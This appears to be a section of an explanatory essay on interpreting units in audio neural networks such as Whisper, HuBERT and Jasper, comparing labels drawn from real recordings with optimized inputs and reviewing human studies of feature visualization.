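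Some units in real audio networks respond to more than one sound. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, a blog post about work from 2023, describes a neuron in the smallest Whisper model. The recordings that activated it most strongly all seemed to contain the same speech sound, but recordings that activated it less strongly showed that it responded to "sh", "ch" and "j". A search for only the strongest input would probably have missed two of these sounds.

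### Names from real recordings

Most of what researchers know about units in audio networks comes from recordings, not from optimized sounds. The main studies looked at four kinds of network:

| Network | Recordings | How the units got their names |
|---|---|---|
| Jasper, a convolutional speech recognizer | The 20 half-second segments that most excite a channel | The most common words or phonemes |
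| Whisper (smallest model) | 10,000 two-second clips | Listening to the strongest clips |
| Whisper (small model) and HuBERT | A varied reference set of 1,000 samples, and aligned speech | Listening, labels, phonemes, average spectrograms and automatic captions |
| M2D, a self-supervised audio model | Eight labelled collections of speech, music and other sounds | The classes in which a neuron is active |

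None of this work optimized an input. In Jasper, channels in shallow layers respond to simple sounds and phonemes, while channels in deep layers respond to parts of words and longer words. For some shallow channels, over 90% of the segments that produce the strongest responses come from speakers of one gender, which suggests that these channels respond to pitch as well as the phoneme. Averaging responses over many speakers reduces this effect, so the channel's label depends more on the speech sound.

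*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* lists 50 consecutive neurons from one layer and names 40 of them. Most names are speech sounds, but two neurons respond to noise and one to a microphone turning on. The post also uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for sounds such as "r" and "n". It notes that relying on recordings may bias the names towards the sounds in the collection, and suggests an optimization method as future work.

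Aparin and colleagues found dictionary features for laughter, whispering, and the beginning and end of speech. They labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half the frames in which the feature was active. By this measure, the features in Whisper's last layer identified the phoneme correctly in 92% of frames, and HuBERT's in 89%. The measure is generous, because a frame counted as correct if at least one active feature had the right label, and about 50 features are active at a time. Automatic captions also left out important details. A feature that responds to the syllable "ba" was captioned "a man is speaking", because the captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds.

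*What Do Neurons Listen To?* finds neurons specific to nearly every class in its eight collections. An otherwise identical network that learned from AudioSet labels had such neurons for 87% of the classes on average, and about half as many neurons per class. Some neurons for one class also responded to others. The "cough" neurons overlapped more with the "dog" neurons than with the "cough" neurons from a second collection, perhaps because the two sounds are similar. When the researchers switched off 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech, a classifier's accuracy fell for both emotions. Switching off random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. This shows that the shared neurons affect the classification, but it doesn't show which property of the voices excites them.

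A name based on recordings is only a hypothesis. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests automatically generated names on examples not used to name the features. The score is the probability that an example that activates the feature ranks above one that doesn't when the name is used to rank them, so guessing scores 0.5. In the layer studied most closely, names for text features scored 0.921, names for audio features 0.653, and names for features that respond to both 0.558. The same test would suit names based on optimized sounds. A listener would describe what the sound seems to contain, and the researcher would use that description to predict the unit's responses to new recordings.

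### Causes and coincidences

Recordings are weakest as evidence when two sounds usually occur together. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, neurons for "train" overlapped more with those for "wind" than with those for trains in the second collection, probably because many train recordings contain wind. Ranking more of these recordings won't show which sound excites a neuron. The argument for optimization in *Feature Visualization* is strongest in such cases, because a search that starts from noise adds wind only if wind raises the response.

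That advantage depends on a fairly weak prior. A generator trained on the same train recordings might be unable to produce a train without wind. The optimized sound would then contain both, as the recordings do, and would have no advantage over dataset examples. A weaker prior allows one sound without the other but makes the result harder to recognize. It is often simpler to edit real recordings, by mixing wind into a quiet clip or removing it from a train clip, and measure the unit's response.

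*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people learn more about an image network from optimized images or from photographs. Ten people saw example images that excited a channel strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%.

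The theorem about maxima implies that optimized images guarantee nothing about a unit's other responses, but in practice people used them to predict those responses much better than chance. The comparison favours photographs, because the test items were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how networks handle natural inputs. Which evidence is more useful depends on the sounds the network will receive. For the band-energy unit, speech clips would probably be the best guide to its responses to other speech, while the optimized hiss would be a better guide to its responses to fans and flutes.

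Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later tested the claim about causes directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy excited a unit more. Someone who knows what causes the response should be able to answer. People were right 60% of the time without example images, 68% with optimized images, and 66 to 67% with photographs or a mixture of the two, so optimized images had no clear advantage over photographs. The experiment measured what people learned from one kind of optimized image, so a researcher might still be able to separate train from wind by measuring responses rather than relying on a listener's impression.

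Both experiments used images from the older Fourier method, and newer methods have done better. Fel and colleagues found that their magnitude-constrained images helped people predict responses when the older images did not. Görgün and colleagues stopped maximizing the response. Their method collects real images, records the distribution of activations in each channel at several layers, and adjusts a new image until its distributions match theirs. This penalizes unusually strong or repetitive activations. For internal neurons, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the target, so background details such as grass behind an animal have less influence.

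CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, correctly labelled 67% of the images that this method made for ResNet50's classes, compared with 13% of the magnitude-constrained images and 69% of real photographs. In a study, 58 people who were not shown the class names also gave better descriptions of this method's images.

This supports the third premise, since the images produce activations much like those of real photographs, but it weakens the second. For a class output, the reference images are random photographs with that label. If ResNet50 had learned to recognize trains mainly by their tracks, photographs of whole trains would still make the result look more like a whole train. An audio version that matched the activations of real barks would have the same problem, because a convincing bark might reflect the chosen recordings more than the unit.
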